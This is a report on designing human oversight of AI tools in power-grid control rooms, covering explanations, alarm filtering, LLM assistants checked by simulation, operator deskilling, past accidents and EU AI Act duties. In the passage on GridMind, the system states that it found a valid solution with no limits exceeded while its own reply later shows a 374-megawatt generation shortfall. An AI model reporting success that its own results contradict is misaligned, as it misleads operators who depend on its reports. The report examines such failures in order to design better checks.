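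An explanation can help reviewers catch errors only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong, and language models can write a plausible case for right and wrong answers alike. The evidence is strongest for explanations that point to something the reader can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants also found mistakes by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

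On balance, the experiments justify a short explanation that refers to evidence on the same screen, but not a long account of the AI's reasoning. They don't show that explanations always increase over-reliance. However, a company should not assume that an explanation helps operators catch errors just because they approve of it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* quotes a finding that, when an AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. For the same reason, the high usability score for GridOptions doesn't establish that it helps operators catch errors.

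Where evidence appears matters because an operator in a hurry may not look for it. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to an AI's sources. In their own experiment, which showed the documents on the same screen, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and nothing else to monitor, so a busy operator would probably open fewer of them.

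Some participants found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, although they did not know its source. An operator could likewise find a simulated line loading more credible because it is shown as 93.2 per cent. The screen should therefore distinguish measured values from simulated ones and avoid needless decimal places.

### Advice in the operator's own terms

An operator also has to understand a recommendation quickly enough to check it. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a United States government laboratory, studied this with ACAT, a neural network that recommends actions to prevent the overloads and voltage problems a component failure would cause. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes the experiment, and *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson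 and colleagues, 2022) adds results on trust.

The study had one participant, a power systems research engineer who had worked for several utilities. In a replica of a control room, he resolved seven problems on a simulated grid, each once with ACAT and once without. The researchers recorded his completion times, his actions and the variation in his heart rate, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. After each trial, he answered questions about trust and workload.

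The participant was slightly slower on average with ACAT, though the difference could easily be chance. Heart-rate measures suggested greater effort with ACAT in three of the six scenarios analysed and less in one, and were mixed in the other two. He generally trusted ACAT less than the written procedures and often disregarded its advice.

ACAT's recommendations were hard to use partly because they identified equipment by numbers from the grid model. Operators know substations by name, so the operator would have had to translate each recommendation before using it. The proposals also departed from normal operating practice. These are useful findings about an early prototype, but a test with one operator can't show how operators in general would respond. The times and trust ratings also don't show whether the advice he disregarded was right.

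The same study describes how operators usually solve such a problem. If a line failure would cause low voltage, they ask in turn whether nearby equipment can raise the voltage, whether there is a generator, whether it is running and, if not, whether it can start. They cut off customers only after trying these remedies. A tool could set out its recommendation in this order, with the evidence for each answer. An operator could then find the first step they disagree with, instead of judging a finished list of actions. The company would have to test whether this improves the correction rate.

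### Asking for a reason

A yes-or-no prompt lets an operator approve a plan without checking anything. Requiring a reason could force a check, but only if the operator cannot give the reason without checking. For example, an operator would have to phone the substation to write "Substation confirmed at 14:06 that the line is in service," but could write "Plan reviewed and accepted" without any check.

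*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) notes that North American grid operators must already document and justify their actions, including by recording measurements or study results and how they reached agreement. It argues that decisions made with AI should meet the same requirement. Such a record would help someone reconstruct the decision later, but there is little direct evidence on whether writing a reason improves the operator's check. Skitka's finding that the word "Verify" did not reliably reduce errors suggests that a general reminder is not enough.

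If operators have to give a reason only when they override a plan, approving it becomes the quickest way to clear the screen. This might suit a company whose main problem is needless overrides, but for the overloaded line it would discourage the operator from acting on a doubt. The operator should have to enter the same fact whether approving or rejecting the plan. Entering a name and a status might take 15 seconds, plus the time for the call. The operator can write a free-text report after the line is safe.

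### Limiting alarms

Even a well-designed recommendation is useless if the operator misses it among hundreds of alarms. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, argue that control rooms can no longer cope by adding screens and expecting operators to supervise everything. Their proposed assistant would identify the tasks that matter and show information only for those, preferably on a single screen. The paper does not test the design with operators.

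Software can reduce the operator's load by grouping alarms that share a cause. If a failed communication link cuts off 50 substations, the operator needs one message about the link instead of 50 about missing measurements. SEA-IT, the alarm assistant under development at NLR, adds each problem's location, priority and the time left to act, according to Kroposki. By June 2026, Choi was presenting it as a dashboard that runs on a company's own computers.

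Filtering alarms saves operators time but can hide a real problem. At 1,000 alarms an hour, a filter that wrongly hides 1 per cent of them hides ten every hour. The screen should show how many alarms have been grouped or hidden, and let the operator open the full list with one click. Alarms that require immediate action should bypass the filter.

Much of this may not require AI. Engineers can review the alarm list and remove duplicates and alarms that require no action, which the process industries call alarm rationalisation. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) shows how to test what AI adds. Its 92 participants were split into four groups of 23 to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, each group with a different combination of alarm rationalisation, on-screen procedures and AI support. A company that introduced all three together could mistakenly credit the AI with an improvement that came from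 a shorter alarm list.

### Simulating a language model's advice

Language models can invent numbers, so developers of grid assistants have conventional software do the calculations. NLR's eGridGPT also tests the model's suggestions before the operator sees them, using a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. As Choi and colleagues describe it, the process has six main stages:

1. The operator asks a question, and the software collects live grid data.
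2. The language model drafts possible actions, which remain hidden.
3. The digital twin simulates them, and the software passes on only the viable ones.
4. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communication link, and the software runs the simulation again.
5. The software removes actions that would cause serious disruption.
6. The operator reviews the remaining options and decides.

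Choi and colleagues present this as a design. The only test they report is on a different task, matching equipment names in the model used for live operation with those in the planning model. eGridGPT did this within minutes, while doing it by hand takes weeks, and simulations using the result closely matched the live model. That could help with the naming problem that ACAT's user had, but the test did not measure the quality of emergency advice, and no operators took part.

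GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is more developed as software. In *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), a language model decides which calculations a question requires and calls standard power-system programs to run them. The software then checks that each program found a solution, that supply matches demand, and that equipment stays within its limits. It takes every number in the reply from a stored result. Kim says in Argonne's *GridMind* that the system verifies all numerical results and recommendations before users see them.

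Jin and colleagues tested the system with six language models from 2025. All six solved a standard scheduling problem every time on a test grid with 118 connection points. The models then had to name the five lines whose failure would be most serious. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 per cent, while GPT-5 Mini gave a different list, with a worst overload of 165 per cent. All six used the same calculation software, which can guarantee the arithmetic but not that a model runs the right calculations. The difference therefore probably came from which calculations GPT-5 Mini ran or how it ranked the results.

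In a demonstration in the same paper, GridMind reported that it had found a solution and that no equipment exceeded its limits. Further down in the reply, it reported that generation was 374 megawatts short of the 4,242 megawatts of demand and suggested checking the data. An operator in a hurry might stop reading before reaching the shortfall. A failed check of this size should appear first and should probably block approval.

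*Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system despite its name, assesses requests to connect to the grid. It instructs the language model to use simulation tools, forces it to call them for calculations, and compares the numbers in its reply with the tools' results. The system passed 49 of 56 scenarios in a test of its ability to correct itself. A company would need to understand the seven failures before relying on the checks.

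These are all tests of software, so they don't show whether operators notice the remaining errors, or whether the word "simulated" makes them check less. Simulation also cannot reveal a mistake in its own data, such as a line under repair that the digital twin lists as in service.

### One screen for the overloaded line

The operator has 15 minutes before the south line trips. While the tool searches, the screen shows the overload and the countdown, and asks which nearby equipment the operator knows to be out of service. It then displays the following, with invented figures:

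| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Open the coupler at Mill Road substation. This takes 1 minute. |
| Simulated result | The south line falls from 110 to 93 per cent of its limit. No other line exceeds 90 per cent. |
| What could make it wrong | The plan needs the east line in service. If it is out, the west line rises to 118 per cent. The database lists the east line as in service, last confirmed yesterday at 18:00. |
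| Check | Call Mill Road. Enter the name of the person who answered and the status of the east line. |
| Alternative | Redispatch. The south line falls to 97 per cent in 6 minutes, at a higher cost. The plan works whether or not the east line is in service. Start by minute 9. |
| If nobody acts | The south line trips at about minute 15. |

The screen shows the substation's name instead of its number in the grid model. It has no confidence percentage or paragraph about how the tool searched. If the east line has a live current sensor, the screen should show its reading beside the database entry. A reading of zero on a line listed as in service is a strong reason to call, though it does not prove that the line is out.

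Suppose the operator phones Mill Road and learns that the east line is out for repair. Given the times used earlier for noticing, understanding and checking, the operator learns this 6 minutes and 30 seconds after the alarm. The operator enters the line's status, which rules out the coupler plan, and orders redispatch with two and a half minutes to spare. If nobody answers by minute 8, the screen should switch to recommending redispatch.

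The warning about the east line is the most valuable part of this screen, but also the hardest to get right. The tool must pick out the one doubtful fact that matters from the hundreds the simulation depends on. If it warns about the wrong line, the operator may phone to check that line, get a reassuring answer and approve the faulty plan. The company should therefore test the screen on its own operators, using both errors that the warning catches and errors that it misses.

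## Keeping operators able to take over

When the AI in a control room fails, the operator has to manage without it, however good the screen is. For the overloaded line, the fallback is redispatch, which works only if the operator can still plan one quickly and unaided, perhaps after years of mostly accepting the tool's plans. Long before control rooms had modern AI, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this is difficult.

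### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then mainly watches the automation and takes over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that both tasks are harder than they look.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced process operators moved a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones made its output swing around the target. An operator who has only monitored the plant for years may handle it like a beginner. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

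Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A company calculating whether a person has time to decide should therefore measure how long it takes operators who have just been monitoring, not ones already running the equipment by hand.

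Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour, so alarms have to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also suspected that early automation relied on the skills of operators who had once run the plant by hand. If so, any loss of skill becomes apparent only when they retire. A grid company that has used an AI tool for five years without difficulty may have learned little about how its newest recruits would cope without it.

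The paper's evidence supports only parts of this argument. Comparing experienced operators with beginners shows that practice matters, but not how fast a skilled operator's ability declines. The simulator results are mixed. In one study, people performed a single simple task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore help in an emergency if it is still working.

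### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known recent evidence that AI erodes skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared how often endoscopists working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

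| Colonoscopies | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided work is unlikely to be due to chance (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so inexperience cannot explain the decline.

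A before-and-after study can show that performance changed, but not that AI caused the change. The study by Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many of the colonoscopies in the study. The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking. Detection with the AI on was no higher than before the centres introduced it. Either the endoscopists' own performance fell far enough to cancel the AI's help, or something else, such as the patients or the workload, lowered detection afterwards, both with and without the AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also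 warned against blaming AI alone.

If AI caused the fall in detection rate, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The researchers suggest that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, the problem was attention, and practice alone may not fix it. These endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI.

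A longer study found no such decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in a gastroenterology journal, describes work by Okumura and colleagues, who followed endoscopists for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. This was also an observational study, it covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

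Skill loss from AI is plausible but unproven on the evidence of these two studies, and neither shows how quickly a grid company's operators would decline. The risk could well be greater in a control room, because endoscopists practise every day, whereas an operator may go months without facing a serious overload. A company can measure any decline by testing its operators without the tool, first before introducing it and then every year.

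### The 2003 blackout

The two accidents that follow show how trained people behave when automation stops working, or when it gives a correct warning that nobody believes. Both involved conventional software rather than modern AI, so they provide no evidence about how often AI fails.

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs events in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local grid company.

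| Time | Event | Response in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | None, because no alarm covers the alarm system |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about a line that tripped and reconnected | Operators have no alarm for it and do not pursue it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | The computer system pages the IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
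| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and disconnects | None |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe they have fixed it | None, and the alarms remain frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again | An operator replies that there is no alarm, so there is no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line disconnects | Operators hear of trouble from callers but think it lies elsewhere |
| 15:41 | A third major line disconnects | A minute later, an operator tells IT that nothing is updating |
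| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects and the cascade begins | The company has never declared an emergency |

For 88 minutes, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, an omission error made by a whole control room. Most of the control system was still collecting good data, so they could have checked the grid screen by screen if they had known that the alarms had failed. Paper charts made the failure harder to notice because they kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading.

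The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. But a MISO analyst had switched off the automatic trigger for its monitoring software while fixing a fault, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. When colleagues noticed, the software still could not produce a valid result, because its model listed as in service a line in southern Ohio that had tripped. A MISO operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was in service, and about 20 minutes passed before someone phoned another coordinator to check. The overloaded-line example depends on the same kind of database error.

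FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off customers to protect the rest of the grid, but they did not know that they needed to use it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled what would have happened if they had cut 500 or 1,000 megawatts of load around Cleveland before the third line failed. It was unclear whether the cuts would have saved that line, which was already touching a tree, but the modelling indicated that they would have kept the fourth line in service.

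The company had trained its operators on the job, with no simulator practice and no formal preparation for emergencies. Its control room had no wall map of the grid, and the operators kept separate handwritten logs, so each had only part of the information. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) therefore attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. Two inexpensive measures might have let the operators take over an hour earlier: an alarm to signal that the alarm system had failed, and a rule that IT staff phone the control room whenever a server fails.

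### The Marshall pipeline spill

The alarms worked in the second accident, when an oil pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010. The Tyee (2012) reports that ten days earlier, an Enbridge vice-president had testified that the control centre's response to a leak "can be almost instantaneous". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the response at Marshall took more than 17 hours.

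According to the NTSB's *Pipeline Accident Report*, the pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Several alarms sounded, including one from the leak-detection system, which had found a large imbalance in the volume of oil. The analyst responsible for that system blamed column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe that often sets off the same alarm during shutdowns and startups. The alarm then cleared by itself because the oil had stopped flowing. At the evening shift change, nobody told the incoming operator about it.

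That operator restarted the line at 4:04 the next morning, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. Enbridge's procedures required a shutdown if column separation lasted more than 10 minutes, but a shift lead and the analyst on duty told the operator to keep pumping. The operator wondered aloud whether the line was leaking. After an hour, with far more oil going in than coming out, another shift lead ordered the line stopped.

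The staff then consulted a supervisor, who thought the cause could be a leak or column separation. The analyst called the alarm false, and the supervisor told the staff to try again. They pumped for another half hour, starting at 7:20 a.m., although an operator at the receiving terminal had raised concern about a leak. As the shift ended, the operator said, "Something about this feels wrong."

A regional manager later approved a third start, partly because nobody had phoned Enbridge about a spill. But residents had been reporting the smell to emergency services since the previous evening. At 11:17 a.m., before the third start, a gas company worker phoned Enbridge and reported that oil was running into a creek. Enbridge began closing valves within a minute.

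About 843,000 gallons had escaped, 81 per cent of it during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms and the clean-up cost more than $767 million.

Enbridge's operators had the final authority to stop the flow without fear of repercussion, but the NTSB found that the team deferred to the analyst, who had become its leader in practice and had gone beyond judging the alarm to propose a cause and a remedy. Few of the staff had experienced a rupture, whereas column separation was routine. The leak-detection software also needed adjusting that morning because of a closed valve, which gave the staff another reason to doubt it.

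At Marshall, a human analyst supplied the wrong explanation. An AI assistant that reads alarms and names their likely cause would have the same role. It would probably also favour common causes over rare ones, and its answer would be just as convenient to accept.

### Does the operator have time to check?

One of Enbridge's operators was running four pipelines on a 12-hour shift. Whether such a workload leaves time for proper checks is a matter of arithmetic:

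checking time = alerts per hour × minutes per proper check × hours on shift.

Suppose a tool sends a grid operator 8 alerts an hour, and a proper check, including a call to the substation, takes 4 minutes. Over a 12-hour shift, that is 96 alerts and 384 minutes of checking. Other duties take 25 minutes an hour, or 300 minutes, which brings the total to 684. Breaks and handovers leave only 630 minutes at the desk, so the operator could not check every alert even if they arrived at regular intervals.

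The company should leave some of each operator's time free. If it plans to fill only 70 per cent of the 630 minutes, each operator has 441 usable minutes. The shift's 684 minutes of work would take 1.55 operators, so it needs two. One operator alone would have 141 minutes left after other duties, enough for 35 proper checks out of 96. Alternatively, the company could reduce the alerts to about three an hour, which one operator could handle. Cutting each check to a minute and a half would let one operator get through almost all 96, but would leave no time for the phone call that makes the check worth doing.

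People given too little time may try to check everything anyway. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many participants checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak points or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that a company should decide which alerts get a full check instead of leaving that to each operator.

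Staffing based on an average hour is also too low for a busy one. When both operators are at their desks and have 25 minutes of other work between them, they have 95 minutes an hour for checking alerts, enough for 23 at 4 minutes each. The company needs a rule for which alerts to skip when more arrive. Extra staff cannot solve an alarm flood, since checking 1,000 alarms an hour would take 67 people.

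### Practising without the AI

Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Congestion forecasts make regular manual practice easier for a grid company. Once a shift, an operator could work out a remedy for one of the next day's predicted overloads before opening the tool's plan, then compare the two. This might take 20 minutes and would put no customers at risk, because neither plan takes effect until the next day. Operators would still need simulators to prepare for a 15-minute emergency.

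Drills should include the AI being wrong as well as absent. For the overloaded line, a company could run these four:

| Drill | What the trainer does | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Shuts the tool down just before the north line trips | Start redispatch by minute 9 without it |
| Silent | Freezes the data while the screen still looks normal | Notice, tell everyone and monitor the grid by hand |
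| Wrong | Lists the east line as in service when it is out for repair | Phone the substation and reject the plan |
| Disbelieved | Has a senior colleague dismiss a correct alarm | Demand independent evidence before carrying on |

The last drill works only if the operator's real colleagues take part. Enbridge trained its operators individually, with instructors playing their colleagues, so nobody practised disagreeing with the analyst or a supervisor. The NTSB recommended that Enbridge train control centre staff together twice a year, as airlines train their crews. Given FirstEnergy's experience, it would make sense to include IT staff. Analysts and supervisors should also have to pass regular tests, which Enbridge required only of operators.

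Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and it makes little sense to train operators only to follow instructions when the company keeps them for their judgement. Operators need more training as automation becomes more reliable, because they see fewer real problems. A company that justifies an AI tool by the staff time it saves should deduct the cost of that training from the savings.

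### Switching to the fallback

At Marshall, the staff justified exceeding a 10-minute limit. A fallback trigger protects against this only if it takes effect by default and someone must produce evidence to stop it. If the pumps had stopped automatically after 10 minutes and stayed off until someone inspected the line, most of the oil pumped that morning would never have reached the broken pipe.

For the overloaded-line tool, the triggers might be:

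- The tool has received no new data for 60 seconds. It hides its recommendations and sounds an alarm.
- A sensor, a colleague or an outside caller contradicts the screen. The operator treats the tool as unavailable until someone has settled the question.
- More than 23 alerts arrive in an hour. The operators stop using the tool's plans and work from the written redispatch plan.

The first trigger follows Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously", which FirstEnergy's flat-lining charts did not do. The limits are illustrative, and a company should tune them in drills. If a trigger fires every week without good reason, staff will learn to explain it away, as Enbridge's staff did when they attributed alarms to column separation.

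Each trigger must also lead to a safe state. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have the equipment shut itself down. A pipeline can stop with its valves closed, but stopping a grid causes the blackout everyone is trying to prevent. The grid's safe state is therefore a less efficient way of running, with more generation near the city and lower flows on the lines. The company has to prepare this mode in advance and decide which customers to cut off if it is not enough. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

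Finally, operators need the authority to stop without penalty, and Marshall shows that a written promise achieves little. The operator with doubts had the authority to stop, but the analyst and the supervisor favoured another start. A stronger rule would let any one person, including the terminal operator, stop the line, and would require someone outside the shift to approve a restart based on new evidence. Managers should also accept needless stops, regardless of who is found to blame for a later accident. Operators who never stop anything needlessly are probably waiting until they are certain, and at Marshall they were not certain until a stranger phoned.

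## Duties of oversight under European Union law

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice compulsory, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Their employer must give them the training and authority to do so. For infrastructure, these duties start on 2 December 2027. A grid company has to classify each of its tools before it knows what the law requires in the control room.

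### The test for a high-risk system

Under the Act, AI can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that must pass an outside safety assessment, or because Annex III lists its use. Control room software will usually come under Annex III, which covers safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Annex III does not list oil, so it would not cover AI that detected leaks in a pipeline like the one at Marshall. Air traffic control comes under aviation law.

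The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the test. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its provider intends it for use as a safety component.
2. That use concerns the running of one of the listed sectors.
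3. The company using it is a "critical entity", which means that a national government has designated it under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services.

Because of the third condition, the same pressure-monitoring AI could be high-risk at a large water company and unregulated at a small one that no government has designated. The vendor may not know whether a customer is designated, because companies need not disclose this. A designated company can instead write the high-risk requirements into the contract. The Commission derives the condition from the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to the directive. Annex III does not mention designation, and a court might read the Act differently.

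The guidelines may also change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, consulted on them until 23 July, and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In late October, the Commission still described them as a draft on its website. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national inspectors will probably use it as their starting point.

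*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. A component without that purpose still qualifies if its failure would endanger them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes these as alternative routes. The amendment also excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

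The provider determines the intended purpose through its manuals, sales material and technical documents, but its freedom to do so is limited. If a provider presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not change this if the marketing promoted those uses. A tool sold purely to cut the cost of congestion could still be a safety component because of what happens when it fails.

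According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft guidelines, an infrastructure system falls within the category only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for instance by detecting situations that may lead directly to harm, limiting the harm, or supervising another safety system. The category excludes software that only informs, organises or optimises, and software used solely for cybersecurity.

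### Classifying three grid tools

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples from each sector. The table applies the closest examples to three tools, assuming that a designated grid company uses the tools.

| Tool | Closest example from the Commission | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | A system that forecasts energy demand, while other systems handle the core safety functions | Not high-risk |
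| Alarm assistant | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | High-risk |
| | Anomaly detection whose findings the operator checks | Not high-risk |
| Overloaded-line tool | A system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, so that operators can switch loads | Not high-risk, but the example is only partly similar |

Demand forecasts are clearly excluded, since the Commission excludes even forecasts of grid imbalances for each 15-minute period. It accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect the grid's stability, but finds no direct link between the system and the harm.

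An alarm assistant like SEA-IT, which filters alarms and reports overloads, seems to fit two examples with opposite classifications. In both, AI looks for anomalies in data from a working electricity grid. The AI is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if an operator checks the anomalies and the AI merely enriches the operator's decision. These descriptions overlap in a control room, where operators check anomalies in order to make decisions about critical functions. Until the Commission explains the difference, the cautious course is to treat such an assistant as high-risk.

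None of the Commission's examples covers a tool that recommends switching. The Commission excludes the outage-warning system because it is one precaution among several, it does not act by itself, and a false warning does not cause an outage. The overloaded-line tool does not act by itself either, but its mistakes can cause an outage, because an operator who approves a faulty plan may overload a third line.

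The answer may therefore depend on how the tool is sold and how quickly operators must act on it. A provider describes a safety function if it advertises protection against cascading failures, but not if it advertises only lower redispatch costs. A day-ahead tool such as GridOptions leaves operators hours to discover a bad plan through other studies, so its failure is less likely to endanger anyone than the failure of a tool that leaves them 15 minutes. A version that opened the coupler itself would be much harder to exclude from the high-risk category. The Commission similarly treats AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic flow.

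### Can an operator's presence make a system low-risk?

In its draft, the European Commission takes the general position that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether the system falls under Annex III. A provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

Yet the classification of the electricity examples depends on the operator's role. The outage-warning system is outside the category partly because the control room decides what to do, and the anomaly detector is outside it because an operator checks its findings. The operator's role does not formally exempt these systems, but it supports the conclusion that they have no direct safety function, which has the same effect as an exemption.

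The examples from other sectors are not consistent on this point. AI that recognises heavy vehicles on weak bridges and AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water only detect dangers, but both are high-risk. A translation tool that helps a transport control centre talk to drivers is also high-risk. Robots that patrol heating plants are not, because they can detect problems but not intervene. The Commission also counts the bridge system as a safety component, comparing it to an emergency button, although the bridge can operate without it. Yet it excludes the outage warning partly because the grid can operate safely without it. These positions are compatible if a safety component is something that infrastructure needs to be safe but not to run. This distinction is subtle and may be hard to apply to software that operators use every day.

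There are good reasons to exclude tools that only inform from the high-risk category. A warning does not move equipment, and a false one may take only a few minutes of the operator's time. Independent protection often remains in place. The Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, for instance, because the existing safety systems keep working without it. Also, if every tool that helped an operator were high-risk, a company might keep a bad alarm list rather than complete the paperwork for a better one. The European Union gave a similar reason for amending the definition, which it thought could make more systems high-risk than their risks justified.

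However, the Commission considers what happens when the outage-warning system gives a false warning, but not when it fails to give a needed one. A missed warning can be more dangerous, as it was in 2003 when FirstEnergy's alarms did not sound. A warning system may also start as one precaution among several and become the only one operators look at. The classification may not reflect that change, because it depends on the intended purpose the provider set before anyone used the system.

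The exclusion is also circular, because it relies on the operator's check working but removes the legal duty to design the tool so that the check can work. Article 14 of the Act mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that give people information or recommendations, and the infrastructure examples tend to leave these systems out.

A provider that decides its tool is not a safety component does not have to document its reasoning or register the tool under the Act. The Act requires both from a provider that uses its separate "filter" for systems that are on the Annex III list but do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a later assessment. The filter would not cover the overloaded-line tool, because the European Commission does not regard a specific recommendation as merely preparatory. Splitting the tool into several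 harmless-looking parts would not help either, because the Commission would assess them together, including when they are linked AI agents.

On balance, the exclusion makes sense when independent protection would prevent the harm, but not when the operator's approval is the only protection. A company can apply a stricter test than the Commission's by asking what would happen if the tool were wrong or gave no warning and the operator trusted it. If the result would be a blackout, the company should meet the high-risk requirements even if the final guidelines exempt the tool. This may go further than the law requires and cost more, but the company would need to do much of the work anyway to find out whether its operators catch errors.

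### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the Act governs human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the amended text as of 27 July 2026. Most of the article applies to the provider, but a grid company that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, explicitly including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider would find it hard to defend a screen that showed a switching plan but gave the operator no way to discover that the plan depended on the east line.

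Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This includes risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from proper use. Given the evidence that people check less carefully over time, a provider should arguably foresee that operators will sometimes approve plans without reading them, and design for that.

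Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the overloaded line, a built-in measure could block approval until the operator enters the east line's status. A measure for the deployer could be an instruction in the manual to phone the substation. The instruction is cheaper for the provider but easier for a busy operator to skip.

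Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The person must be able to | With the overloaded-line tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that plans depend on the outage database, and notice if the data freeze |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that a long run of good plans makes people check less |
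| Interpret the output correctly | Recognise the substation by name, and tell simulated values from measured ones |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject the coupler plan and order redispatch |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch the tool off and work from the written redispatch plan |

The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of these, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it, as Skitka's students did after training. A provider could satisfy the wording with a page in the manual, but displaying an alternative plan or a live sensor reading would probably reduce the bias more.

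The requirement for a stop function needs some interpretation in a grid, because an operator can halt the tool but not the flow of electricity. The tool's safe state therefore has to include a working fallback. If the operators can no longer plan a redispatch by hand, stopping the tool does not leave the grid in a safe state.

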